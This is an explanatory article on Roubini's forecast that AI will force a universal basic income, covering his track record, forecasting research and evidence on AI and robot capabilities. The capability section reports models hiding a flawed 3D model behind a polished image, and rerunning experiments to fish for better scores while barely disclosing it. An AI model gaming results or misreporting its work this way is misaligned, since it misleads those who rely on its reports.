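# Nouriel Roubini's prediction that AI will make a universal basic income necessary

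## What did Roubini predict?

In July 2026 the American economist Nouriel Roubini predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will replace a large part of the workforce within 20 to 25 years, and that everyone will eventually need some form of universal basic income. Roubini is a professor emeritus at New York University's Stern School of Business and heads a consultancy, Roubini Macro Associates. He is nicknamed "Dr. Doom" for his bleak forecasts, and he warned of the 2008 financial crisis before it began.

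A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to every person, with no income test or work requirement. Some advocates also specify a minimum amount. In Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure describes a payment high enough to free people from economic insecurity. Technology executives have taken up the idea as an answer to automation, though Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has since backed away from it. Early in 2026, Britain's investment minister said the government was weighing a basic income for workers in industries where AI threatens jobs. A payment limited to those workers would not be universal, but people often use the term this loosely, as Roubini does.

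### The interview of 17 July 2026

The prediction came up when an interviewer on Bloomberg Television asked Roubini how to repair Social Security, the federal program that pays American pensions mainly out of a tax on wages. A trust fund covers the gap between what the tax brings in and what pensioners receive. That fund is due to run out by 2032, and the program could not then pay full benefits. One common proposal is to raise the retirement age, so that people pay in for longer and draw a pension for fewer years.

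Roubini replied that this will not be enough because AI and robots will have replaced so many workers, Ma (2026) reported for Fortune in *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income*. His reasoning is presumably that a higher retirement age helps only if people in their late sixties can find work. If machines do the work, people waiting for a pension have no wage to live on, and Social Security collects no tax from them. "Eventually, we need some form of universal basic income for everybody," Roubini said. Although the question was about pensions, he meant this income to cover working life as well as retirement.

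Over the rest of the interview he sketched how the economy would get there. Put in order, the prediction has four steps:

1. AI develops into artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all mental work.
2. AI and robots replace a large part of the workforce in 20 to 25 years, which from July 2026 means between 2046 and 2051.
3. Economic growth rises to as much as 4 percent a year by 2030, 6 percent by 2040 and 10 percent by 2050.
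4. The government takes a share of the gains from the "winners" and spreads it among everyone else.

The robots in the second step matter because AGI alone can do only mental work. An AI that knows how to fix a pipe, for example, would still need a body to do it.

Roubini had explained the job losses more fully in an earlier television interview, most likely the one he gave Bloomberg on 18 February 2026 (Dailymotion carries a transcript). He spoke of "permanent technological unemployment", a lasting loss of work because machines do it more cheaply than people. In ordinary job turnover, a worker who loses one job to a machine finds another. He argued that demand for workers would first rise for a few years, because somebody has to build the data centers and because investment would boom across the economy, though he conceded that first jobs for college graduates were already scarce. He expected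 demand for labor to fall only later, in a curve he likened to an upside-down J. A strong job market in 2027 or 2028 would therefore not count against his forecast.

Roubini offered two routes for the fourth step, ex-post and ex-ante redistribution. Ex-post redistribution means taxing incomes after people and companies have earned them and paying the money to others. His example was a basic income. Ex-ante redistribution means spreading ownership or opportunity before anyone earns the income. His example was "some form of socialism", by which he meant that the government would "take over some fraction of the big tech firms". He said AI companies were already willing to hand over stakes, alluding to a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving up 5 percent.

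The two routes can give households the same amount of money. Suppose an AI company makes $100 of profit and pays all of it out. Under the ex-post route, the government taxes $30 and distributes it. Under the ex-ante route, the government already owns 30 percent of the shares, so it receives a $30 dividend that it can distribute instead. The routes differ in who owns the company, and so in who gains when its value rises and who can vote on how it is run. Dividends from public shares could also pay for a basic income, so the routes are compatible, although Roubini presented them as an either-or choice.

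"Socialism" is a strong word for a government holding a minority of the shares in a few technology companies, since most of the economy would stay in private hands. The interview would probably have drawn less attention if Roubini had said "a public investment fund" instead.

### His words and the headlines

Several retellings changed Roubini's forecast. He gave 20 to 25 years for the replacement of workers and said only that a basic income would come "eventually". IBTimes UK's *'Dr. Doom' Predicts AI Will Force Universal Basic Income Within 25 Years* (2026) applied the deadline to the basic income instead. Under the original wording, if the United States had mass unemployment but no basic income in 2051, the second step of the forecast would have come true and the fourth would still be open.

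Some reports also changed whose economy would grow. IBTimes UK wrote of global output, and on the Greek site Sofokleousin Νιάκα (2026), in *Ρουμπινί*, presented the 6 and 10 percent as growth of world GDP. (GDP, gross domestic product, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year.) Ma's report mentions GDP without naming a country. Roubini's other interviews indicate fairly clearly that he meant the United States. In January he forecast American growth of as much as 4 percent by the end of the decade, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics* (2026). In the Dailymotion transcript he starts from the growth potential of the United States and projects it rising to 10 percent. The reports of his November interview also give the 10 percent as an American figure. Global growth of 10 percent would be a much bigger claim, because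 countries with few data centers and little capital would have to boom as well.

OECD's *Economist Nouriel Roubini Predicts AI-Induced Job Losses Will Necessitate Universal Basic Income* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, classes the forecast as an "AI hazard" and describes job losses "forcing governments" to act. The entry does not represent the organization's official views. Ma writes that Roubini considers a basic income or socialism inevitable, which is a fair reading of the July interview. Roubini's statement that "we need" a basic income does not by itself predict that Congress will provide one. But he also said that "we'll have" redistribution by one route or the other, and that the government "is going to take over" part of the big technology firms. These are definite predictions of redistribution in general, though not of a basic income in particular.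 He was just as definite in the earlier interview, where he said that governments will redistribute because the alternative is a revolution. Daniel (2022), in *Fortune speaks to Nouriel Roubini*, had already put "the inevitable UBI solution" in a headline.

### Why he calls it optimistic

When the interviewer pressed him, Roubini denied that this was a gloomy forecast. He said the forecast assumes 10 percent growth and "machines doing all the work", both of which he considers good news.

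The case rests on the size of the economy. If growth climbed evenly from about 2 percent in 2026 through the rates Roubini names, the American economy would be roughly four times its present size by 2050. At a steady 2 percent it would be about 1.6 times as large. With a fourfold economy, a government that collected a quarter of all output would have as much to hand out as the whole country produces today. Hence his remark in the earlier interview that 10 percent growth with 80 percent unemployment is the better world to be in, since the state can then tax the winners. (He also said there that output would double every five years. At 10 percent growth it takes a little over seven.)

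Roubini's optimism is about production, and ordinary households benefit only if the fourth step, redistribution, happens. Without it, his forecast describes a very rich country in which most people have no income from work. Roubini is open about this, and he expects the redistribution to come.

His phrases also describe different outcomes. If machines replace "a large part" of the workforce, many people still have jobs, but "machines doing all the work" would leave nobody employed. A basic income that people receive while they work assumes that some people still have jobs. In July he did not say which outcome he meant, at least in the published accounts, but elsewhere he has put a number on the extent of the job losses.

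### Eighty percent unemployment

In another Bloomberg interview in mid-November 2026, Roubini said that 80 percent unemployment is possible by 2050 if the United States gets its AI productivity boom. This comes from two second-hand accounts, BigGo Finance's *'Dr. Doom' Roubini Turns Bearish on AI* (2026) and, in Chinese, 东方财富网's *AI未来将美国失业率推升至80%？* (2026). They agree on the substance, but his exact wording is uncertain. With the boom, American growth would rise from 2 to 10 percent over the same period. He expected extreme inequality along the way, with the gains going to technology insiders and the companies that deploy AI, while low-skilled workers face displacement.

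The 80 percent unemployment figure had been part of Roubini's forecast for well over a year when reporters led with it in November. Taggart (2025), in *Nouriel Roubini*, had billed a podcast with him under the question of 80 percent unemployment by 2045. In the Dailymotion transcript, from months before the November reports, Roubini pairs 10 percent growth with 80 percent unemployment, without the qualifier "possible". This record is hard to square with BigGo Finance's account of the forecast as a marked turn from his earlier optimism.

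His examples of ex-ante redistribution did change, from public stakes in technology companies to universal health care and a universal inheritance, which would give every citizen some starting capital. The inheritance idea goes back at least to 1797, when, according to Quartz, Thomas Paine proposed paying all citizens a lump sum from a tax on inherited land. For ex-post redistribution, Roubini described today's means-tested benefits, which go only to people whose income or wealth is below a limit, gradually turning into a basic income. He said that the country already has a "means-tested" basic income, pointing to New York City, where top earners face a combined marginal tax rate of 54 percent. That is a contradiction by the usual definition, because a basic income has no means test. But if "some form of" basic income can include larger versions of food stamps and unemployment benefits, the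 fourth step is much easier to reach than the headlines imply.

An unemployment rate of 80 percent would leave about one in eight American adults with a job, if the labor force stayed at its 2024 share of the adult population. The labor force is everyone working or looking for work, and the unemployment rate is the share of it without a job, so people who have stopped looking aren't counted. In 2024 the labor force averaged 62.6 percent of adults in the United States; most of the rest were retired, studying, ill or caring for family. If only a fifth of the labor force had jobs, that would be 12.5 percent of adults. At the October 2026 unemployment rate of 4.1 percent, the same calculation gives 60 percent.

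That calculation assumes labor force participation stays fixed, but it would surely fall. People who see no prospect of a job tend to stop looking, and a basic income would let more of them do so. The table shows the official unemployment rate if half of those without work stop looking.

| Out of every 100 adults | Now | 80 percent unemployment, participation unchanged | Same job losses, half the jobless stop looking |
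|---|---|---|---|
| Have a job | 60 | 13 | 13 |
| Are looking for one | 3 | 50 | 25 |
| Are neither working nor looking | 37 | 37 | 62 |
| Official unemployment rate | 4.1 percent | 80 percent | 67 percent |

If every jobless person gave up looking, the official unemployment rate would fall to zero while seven adults in eight had no work. The forecast therefore makes more sense as a claim that about four in five jobs will be gone than as a prediction of the rate the Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish in 2050. The share of adults with a job is a better measure of whether the forecast comes true.

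## How did Roubini reach this view, and how good is his record?

Roubini used to share the usual view among economists that new technology destroys particular jobs but not jobs in general. He made an exception for AI in *MegaThreats*, his October 2022 book about ten global dangers, most of them involving debt, inflation, geopolitics or the climate. He explained why in *The AI Threat* (Roubini 2023), an essay drawn from the book.

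### The argument of 2022

Roubini argues that in earlier industrial revolutions, workers who lost their jobs could move to another sector. Factories hired surplus farm workers, and service businesses hired people when manufacturing jobs disappeared. The good service jobs required thinking that machines couldn't do. In his view, AI removes this option because it replaces mental work too. It took over routine jobs first, then mental jobs that follow a fixed sequence of steps, and he expected creative work to be next. Technology companies would not absorb the displaced workers either, because they employ so few people. In late 2021, Meta was worth $942 billion and had roughly 60,000 workers, while Ford was worth $77 billion and had 186,000.

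The comparison with Ford is weaker than it looks because most displaced farmhands did not go to work for tractor makers. Meta's small payroll is therefore poor evidence about where displaced office workers might go. The argument depends on Roubini's other claim, that AI could also do whatever new jobs appear.

Roubini was fairly cautious in 2022. He wrote that AI "may be" the first technology to destroy jobs overall, and in places he seemed to expect bad jobs rather than no jobs. He also wrote that nobody knows how long machines will take to make most workers irrelevant. The closest thing to a timetable in the essay is an estimate from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who told him that the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, was about twenty years away.

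Roubini saw a danger to businesses as well as workers. People who lose their wages buy less, and the rich save much of what they gain, so companies could run short of customers for the goods their robots make. Redistribution would keep those customers spending. He proposed taxing the winners and listed several ways to share the money, including a basic income, more generous public services, and an ownership stake in all firms for everyone. He called the last "a form of socialism". He had therefore raised both options nearly four years before July 2026, when he presented a choice between a basic income and socialism.

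He was much less sure in November 2022 that any of it would happen. He told Daniel that there would be a risk of revolution if governments did nothing, but he called a basic income impossible for the time being because $1,000 a month would cost 20 percent of GDP. Even in a future of mass unemployment, he was "not sure" it would be politically feasible, partly because people want the dignity of work. The word "inevitable" in the headline was stronger than anything he said about basic income in the published interview.

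### From doom to boom

His outlook for growth then improved. In 2022 he expected stagflation, meaning high inflation with little or no growth. By August 2024 he was telling nervous investors that no severe downturn was coming soon, according to *'Dr. Doom' Nouriel Roubini is actually upbeat about the economy* (Ma, 2024). But he still called the progress of humanoid robots "terrifying" in January 2025, in Yahoo Finance's *Humanoid Robots May Upend Economy, Warns Nouriel "Dr. Doom" Roubini*.

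In November 2025 Roubini set out the optimistic case in an essay for the Financial Times, which Roytburg and Lichtenberg (2025) summarized in *'Dr. Doom' Nouriel Roubini breaks with the crowd on the AI bubble*. He estimated that America's potential growth, the rate the economy can sustain without overheating, could double from 2 to 4 percent by the end of the decade. Goldman Sachs expected 2.3 percent in the early 2030s. Roubini argued that "tech trumps tariffs", because trade policy comes and goes while innovations build on one another for decades. In January 2026 he put the gains from AI at four times the combined drag from tariffs, fiscal risks and geopolitical shocks, according to Bloomberg Government. If technology adds two percentage points to annual growth, as he believes, the drag would be half a point.

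By February Roubini was calling himself "Dr. Boom". In the Dailymotion transcript, the interviewers ask what became of the man who wrote *MegaThreats*, and he replies that the book already contained the optimistic case. He says he had written that growth would accelerate if certain technologies worked, and that they have worked since then. ChatGPT, for instance, came out a few weeks after the book.

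The arrival of the technology can't be the whole explanation for Roubini's change of mood. *The AI Threat* appeared in the summer of 2023, months after ChatGPT, and in it he still wrote "I do not foresee a happy future". That explanation has some merit, though, since *MegaThreats* includes a chapter on a more "utopian" future.

The table sets his statements side by side.

| Date | Growth | Jobs | Redistribution |
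|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stagflation and a severe recession soon | AI may destroy jobs overall; no date | Basic income, public services or shares in all firms; unsure that a basic income is politically feasible |
| February 2025 | An enormous increase in wealth | 80 percent unemployment by 2045 | Basic income, partly paid for by taxing AI |
| February 2026 | 4 percent by 2030, 10 percent between 2046 and 2050 | More demand for workers at first, then 80 percent unemployment | Larger versions of today's benefits |
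| July 2026 | 4 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2040, 10 percent by 2050 | AI and robots replace a large part of the workforce in 20 to 25 years | Basic income or public stakes in technology firms |
| November 2026 | 10 percent by 2050 | 80 percent unemployment possible by 2050 | Basic income, universal inheritance, universal health care |

Roubini's growth forecast changed completely, and his jobs forecast now includes a number and a date. His remedies stayed much the same, but he went from doubting that a basic income was feasible to saying that redistribution will come. His new growth forecast may explain this shift, since higher growth would leave much more to redistribute, though he has not said so.

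### Was November 2026 a reversal?

In the July interview, Roubini had already predicted both a boom by 2030 and mass unemployment by 2050, which are compatible. BigGo Finance nevertheless suggested that he had changed his view. It pointed out that he had been bullish for a year and had forecast that productivity growth would rise from 1.9 to 3 percent by 2030.

Jan Krikke also wrote in an earlier Asia Times column that Roubini expected job losses of up to 80 percent "in many sectors" within about 20 years, followed by a basic income. The column is undated, but Krikke mentions an interview "last month" in which Mark Zuckerberg said AI would soon do the work of mid-level engineers. Zuckerberg said that in January 2025, so the column almost certainly dates from February 2025, the same month as Taggart's podcast. Job losses of up to 80 percent in many sectors are a smaller claim than 80 percent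 unemployment across the economy, and Krikke may have been paraphrasing loosely. Either way, Roubini was forecasting enormous job losses 21 months before his supposed turn.

The predicted date moved from 2045 in Taggart's headline to 2050 in the November reports. Five years is a small change in a forecast this long, but it happened in less than two years.

### The forecasts of 2006 and 2022

Roubini owes his reputation to a warning he gave in 2006 that the American housing bubble would burst, the mortgages behind it would go bad, and the damage would spread to the banks and cause a deep recession. Few economists agreed. "He sounded like a madman in 2006," Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund later told the New York Times. The recession began at the end of 2007, and the banking crisis peaked in 2008. It was a good forecast because Roubini got the mechanism right as well as the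 outcome.

Roubini's best-known forecast of 2022 failed. The Federal Reserve was raising US interest rates to bring down inflation, and economists disagreed about whether this would cause a recession. In July he called those who expected only a short and shallow one "totally delusional". In November he told Daniel that avoiding a "hard landing", a recession brought on by the rate rises, was "near mission impossible". He thought the downturn would probably be as bad as the one after 2008 and that shares could fall another 30 percent, and he would not rule out a variant of the Great Depression.

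The economy kept growing. Inflation fell from 9.1 percent in June 2022 to 3.7 percent by September 2023, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies was up more than 16 percent for the year. *Wall Street's Dr. Doom is sounding downright sunny* (Daniel 2023) reported that Roubini conceded that month that a real hard landing no longer looked likely. In 2024 the economy grew by 2.8 percent. The Wall Street consensus in 2023 had also wrongly predicted a recession, but Roubini had forecast a far worse one and ridiculed the people who came closer.

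Roubini based his mistaken 2022 forecast on a historical pattern. In 60 years, he said, the Fed had never started raising rates with inflation above 5 percent and unemployment below 5 percent without causing a hard landing. That pattern broke in 2023. His AI forecast, by contrast, can be right only if a much older pattern breaks, in which new technology ends up creating at least as many jobs as it destroys. So the failure of his 2022 forecast does not show that he is wrong about AI. If anything, it shows that economic patterns do break, but also that Roubini can be very sure of himself and mistaken.

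He made a smaller forecasting error more recently. In his Financial Times essay of November 2025, he predicted a near-term "growth recession", a spell of growth below the economy's potential. Three months later he told Bloomberg that growth was accelerating and that the growth recession "everybody" had predicted had not arrived, without mentioning that he had predicted it too.

Roubini's own account of his record is more flattering. On *Foresights*, a page of his website, he calls himself "Dr. Realist" and says that most of his predictions of economic and financial stress have come true. He lists his predictions of the European currency crisis of 1992, the Asian crisis of 1997 and the crash of 2008, along with the technology boom he now expects. He also includes some optimistic predictions made despite prevailing fears, such as that Greece would keep the euro and that China would avoid a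 hard landing, which show that he doesn't only predict disaster. He counts *MegaThreats* as a success too, but omits his failed prediction of a hard landing in the United States.

In February 2026 he defended the book, saying it had predicted lower growth and higher inflation and "that's exactly what happened". That is hard to accept for the United States, where inflation had peaked four months before the book came out and fell quickly afterwards, while growth held up.

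Roubini's critics have their own list. William Bernstein, an investment writer who reviewed *MegaThreats* for Advisor Perspectives, recalls that Roubini told a reporter in June 2009 that he was "95% in cash". The S&P 500 had gained 449 percent by the end of October 2022. Bernstein also complains that Roubini gives eleven reasons to expect stagflation and none to doubt it. Both lists are selective, so neither shows what share of all his forecasts came true.

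### Does one famous success make a good forecaster?

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), business-school researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang concluded that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derived this from a mathematical model and checked it against two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists.

Twice a year the newspaper asked about 50 economists for exact forecasts of growth, inflation, unemployment and other measures. Denrell and Fang studied the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast. If the average forecast for unemployment was 5 percent, for example, a result of 6 percent or more, or 4 percent or less, would count. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall.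 The economist with the highest number and proportion of correct extreme forecasts had by far the worst overall record.

A forecaster can correctly predict an extreme event by knowing something others don't, or by making extreme forecasts all the time or overreacting to every hint. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* identifies overreacting to hints as the trait that makes such predictions more likely. Extreme events are rare, so sensible forecasters seldom predict them, and many of the people who correctly predict one will be those who habitually make extreme forecasts or overreact. In Harvard Business Review's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell says that when an entrepreneur makes a fortune from one idea, it is probably "his one hit among many failures".

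*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the effect in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes that vary around zero, about two thirds of them between −1 and 1. A skilled forecaster knows part of what drives each outcome. An extremist knows just as much but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the skilled forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. Among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, however, the skilled forecaster missed by 1.35 and the extremist by only 1.16. People who check forecasts only after a catastrophe would therefore pick the less accurate forecaster. Lerch and colleagues include the 2008 New York Times headline "Dr. Doom" among their examples of the media's focus on extreme events.

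Bernstein draws a similar conclusion about Roubini from the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tracked experts' predictions for about two decades. Tetlock found that people who forecast either boom or doom do especially badly, and that experts who are famous in the media tend to be less accurate. Roubini has now been famous for forecasting both. But Bernstein says Roubini does not have the fault Tetlock considered worst, seeing the whole world through a single theory.

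The Wall Street Journal evidence has limits. A post on the investment blog Daily Speculations objects that Denrell and Fang used only three years of data, already old by the time of the post, and a measure of accuracy that the blogger had never seen before. The first objection is serious, because the American economy had no recession between mid-2002 and mid-2005. The threshold for an extreme forecast is also low for some of the figures. If economists on average expect 3 percent growth, a forecast of 3.6 percent counts as extreme, though it is far from predicting a collapse like that of 2008. The simulation doesn't depend on those three years, but it shows only that the effect can occur, and its extreme forecaster is biased by design.

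Even if the finding is solid, it describes a tendency in a group, and some people who predict a crash are better forecasters than others. To find out whether Roubini is one of them, someone would have to score all his forecasts, including the dull ones that people have forgotten. The research justifies giving his AI forecast little extra weight for his being right about 2008, but it gives no reason to think the forecast is false.

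Roubini's forecast would be hard to score in any case, because it is a single prediction that can't be checked until around 2050, and he has attached no probability to it. The economists in the survey repeatedly gave figures that could be checked within months, so each economist's results could be averaged. In February 2026 Roubini called his forecast "my bet", and in November he reportedly said that 80 percent unemployment was "possible", which almost no outcome could disprove.

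Roubini's prediction could be graded if it came with a probability. The Brier score, a standard measure, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who gave mass unemployment a 90 percent chance would score 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it didn't, while one who gave it a 20 percent chance would score 0.64 if it happened and 0.04 if it didn't. But a single score would reveal little about the forecaster's skill.

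Part of the forecast can be checked much sooner, though. Roubini expects growth of about 4 percent by 2030, and if it is still near 2 percent then, the later rise to 10 percent that he predicts will look doubtful. If growth does reach 4 percent, that will support his view of growth but hardly test his view of jobs, since he expects the job losses to come later.

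## Could AI and robots do most jobs within 25 years?

Roubini expects AI and robots to have replaced a large part of the American workforce by some point between 2046 and 2051. For that to happen, AI has to become able to do the tasks that make up a job, and then the whole job for less than a worker costs. Employers then have to replace the workers. Years can pass between these steps.

Roubini's forecast is about employers replacing workers, but most news about AI is about the tasks it can do. An AI that matches payments to invoices, for example, can do one of a bookkeeper's tasks. To take over the whole job, it would also have to chase missing receipts, notice when a supplier's bill looks odd, and cost less than the bookkeeper, even counting the wages of whoever checks its work. Even then, the bookkeeper would keep the job until the firm decided to trust the AI and reorganized the office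 around it.

### Work at a computer

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can finish unaided. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its standard measure, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the best models reached about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. That works out at a doubling every four or five months.

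A worker who succeeds half the time isn't much use, so METR also publishes a figure for 80 percent success. In April 2026 that figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert on a forecasting panel expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In early May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. METR (2026) later rated Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

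Most paid work comes with vaguer instructions than a test does, and AI does much worse when instructions are vague. In 2025 OpenAI compared AI with experienced professionals from 44 occupations on tasks with detailed specifications. Human raters preferred the best model's work in 47 percent of cases, according to Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*. Around the same time, the best AI agent completed only 2.5 percent of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard.

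That set of projects, the Remote Labor Index, is probably the best test of AI on real paid work. It consists of 240 commissions in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's, and the AI passes if its work is at least as good. By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8 percent, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a sixfold rise in less than a year, but Fable 5 still failed about five projects out of six. Some failures are hard to spot. When asked to redesign a bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model and hid the flaws with an attractive picture from an image generator.

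The test also gives a rough idea of cost. An average project was worth about $580 and took a professional 25 hours. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If it always spent the full $150, a client who gave it every project would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, plus the cost of having someone find the failures. A sensible client would give AI only the kinds of work it does well, and for that work it is already much cheaper than a person. Software can't yet replace human checkers. An automated judge passed GPT-5.5's work almost three times as often as the human evaluators did.

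Even if METR's trend continues until AI can handle tasks lasting months, AI would not necessarily be able to do most jobs, because the length of a job is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. In the freelance results, the agents did no worse on projects that take people longer. They could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some work in minutes that takes people hours.

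Newer models than Fable 5 have come out since July, and the research group Epoch AI has tested them on its own staff's work. The test covers 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief*. In October the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The next month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither those two models nor four others met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 did better in a simulation of nine-hour workdays described in EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). It completed 69.6 percent of the days, though that would still be a low rate for an employee, and 13 of the 18 models tested completed less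 than 20 percent.

### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a full computer. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

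The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course afterwards. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, got dozens of negative reviews, and responded by adding caveats. They then stopped with hours left and more than half the money unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. But a second run on one of the questions, with a different model and different software, produced nearly all the same failures.

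In the other experiment, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups, if at all. Fable 5 noted during the work that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still fell short of its result.

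Few people work in AI research, but automating it matters to Roubini's timeline because it might speed up progress everywhere else. Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. METR thought Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

The business professor Ethan Mollick is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. He adds that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

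### Robots

Physical work poses four separate problems, and solving one of them doesn't solve the rest.

Dexterity is the ability to handle things of unknown shape, weight and softness. People feel an object start to slip and tighten their grip without thinking, whereas a robot's cameras can't see what its fingers cover. Reliability is how often the robot succeeds. A robot that makes 1,000 grasps in a shift and succeeds at 99 percent of them will fail ten times, and a person may have to fix the problem each time.

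Humanoids are harder to make safe than ordinary industrial robots, which are bolted to the floor behind a fence and stop when the power is cut. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone nearby. Finally, a humanoid has to cost less than a worker, after accounting for repairs, supervision and its slower pace, and less than simpler machines such as conveyor belts, which move boxes more cheaply than humanoids do.

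Humanoid robots had begun doing paid work by 2025, but only on a narrow range of tasks. Agility Robotics' Digit had been moving plastic bins in a Georgia warehouse since 2024. Figure AI reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over 11 months. They ran for about 1,250 hours in total, less than a full-time employee works in a year, and the forearm failed more often than any other part. The market research firm Omdia estimated worldwide humanoid shipments at about 13,000 in 2025, when more than 160 million Americans had jobs.

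Roubini had expected much more. In January 2025 he told Yahoo Finance that humanoids would follow factory workers, builders, chefs and housekeepers around, learn their jobs within months and could then replace them. "It's happening in the next literally year or two," he said. The two years end in January 2027. He was right that humanoids would work in factories, though they had started before he spoke. But loading the same parts all day is much simpler than learning a chef's job by watching one. When the robot maker 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have people steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

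Economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 also expected household robots to take longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that they gave a 47 percent chance to a moderate scenario for 2030, in which robots can find their way around homes and do basic tasks, and 14 percent to a rapid one, in which robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Roubini's remark was almost certainly years too early.

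This doesn't rule out his forecast for 2050, which allows far more time. If manufacturers doubled their output every two years from 13,000 humanoids, they would be building about 13 million a year by 2045. The world already makes several times as many cars, so building enough robots is not an obvious obstacle. It is much less certain that they will be good enough to be worth buying.

### What forecasters expect

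In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) when AGI would exist. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system would have to do this on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

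The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. After accounting for the possibility that AGI doesn't come this century, the experts' answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

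This test is stricter than Roubini's forecast requires in some ways, because an employer can replace an average worker with an average machine, and a "large part" of the workforce is less than every occupation. It is more lenient in others. It ignores physical work, and it allows a system to cost five times as much as the worker, though few employers would switch at that price.

AI researchers gave a similar date in 2023. In a survey of almost 3,000 of them by Katja Grace and colleagues, they put a 50 percent chance on AI being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* slightly misstates this result by applying the date to every job. When the survey asked a different group of respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, the answer was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close.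 The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the phrasing, which is a good reason not to rely on either date.

Others expect this to happen sooner. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that work would be "optional" in perhaps 10 to 20 years, or between 2035 and 2045. He sells both AI and robots, and his forecasts for self-driving cars were years too early. Forecasters who specialize in AI have been moving their dates earlier. FutureSearch tracks when a selection of them expect AI to be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Everyone in the group who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. Only one of them had done so in 2025.

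| Forecast | What would be true | Includes physical work? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2025 | Work is optional | Yes | 2035 to 2045 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Yes | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2047, if this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | No | 2050, if this century |
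| Roubini, 2026 | AI and robots have replaced a large part of the workforce | Yes | 2046 to 2051 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | Yes | 2116 |

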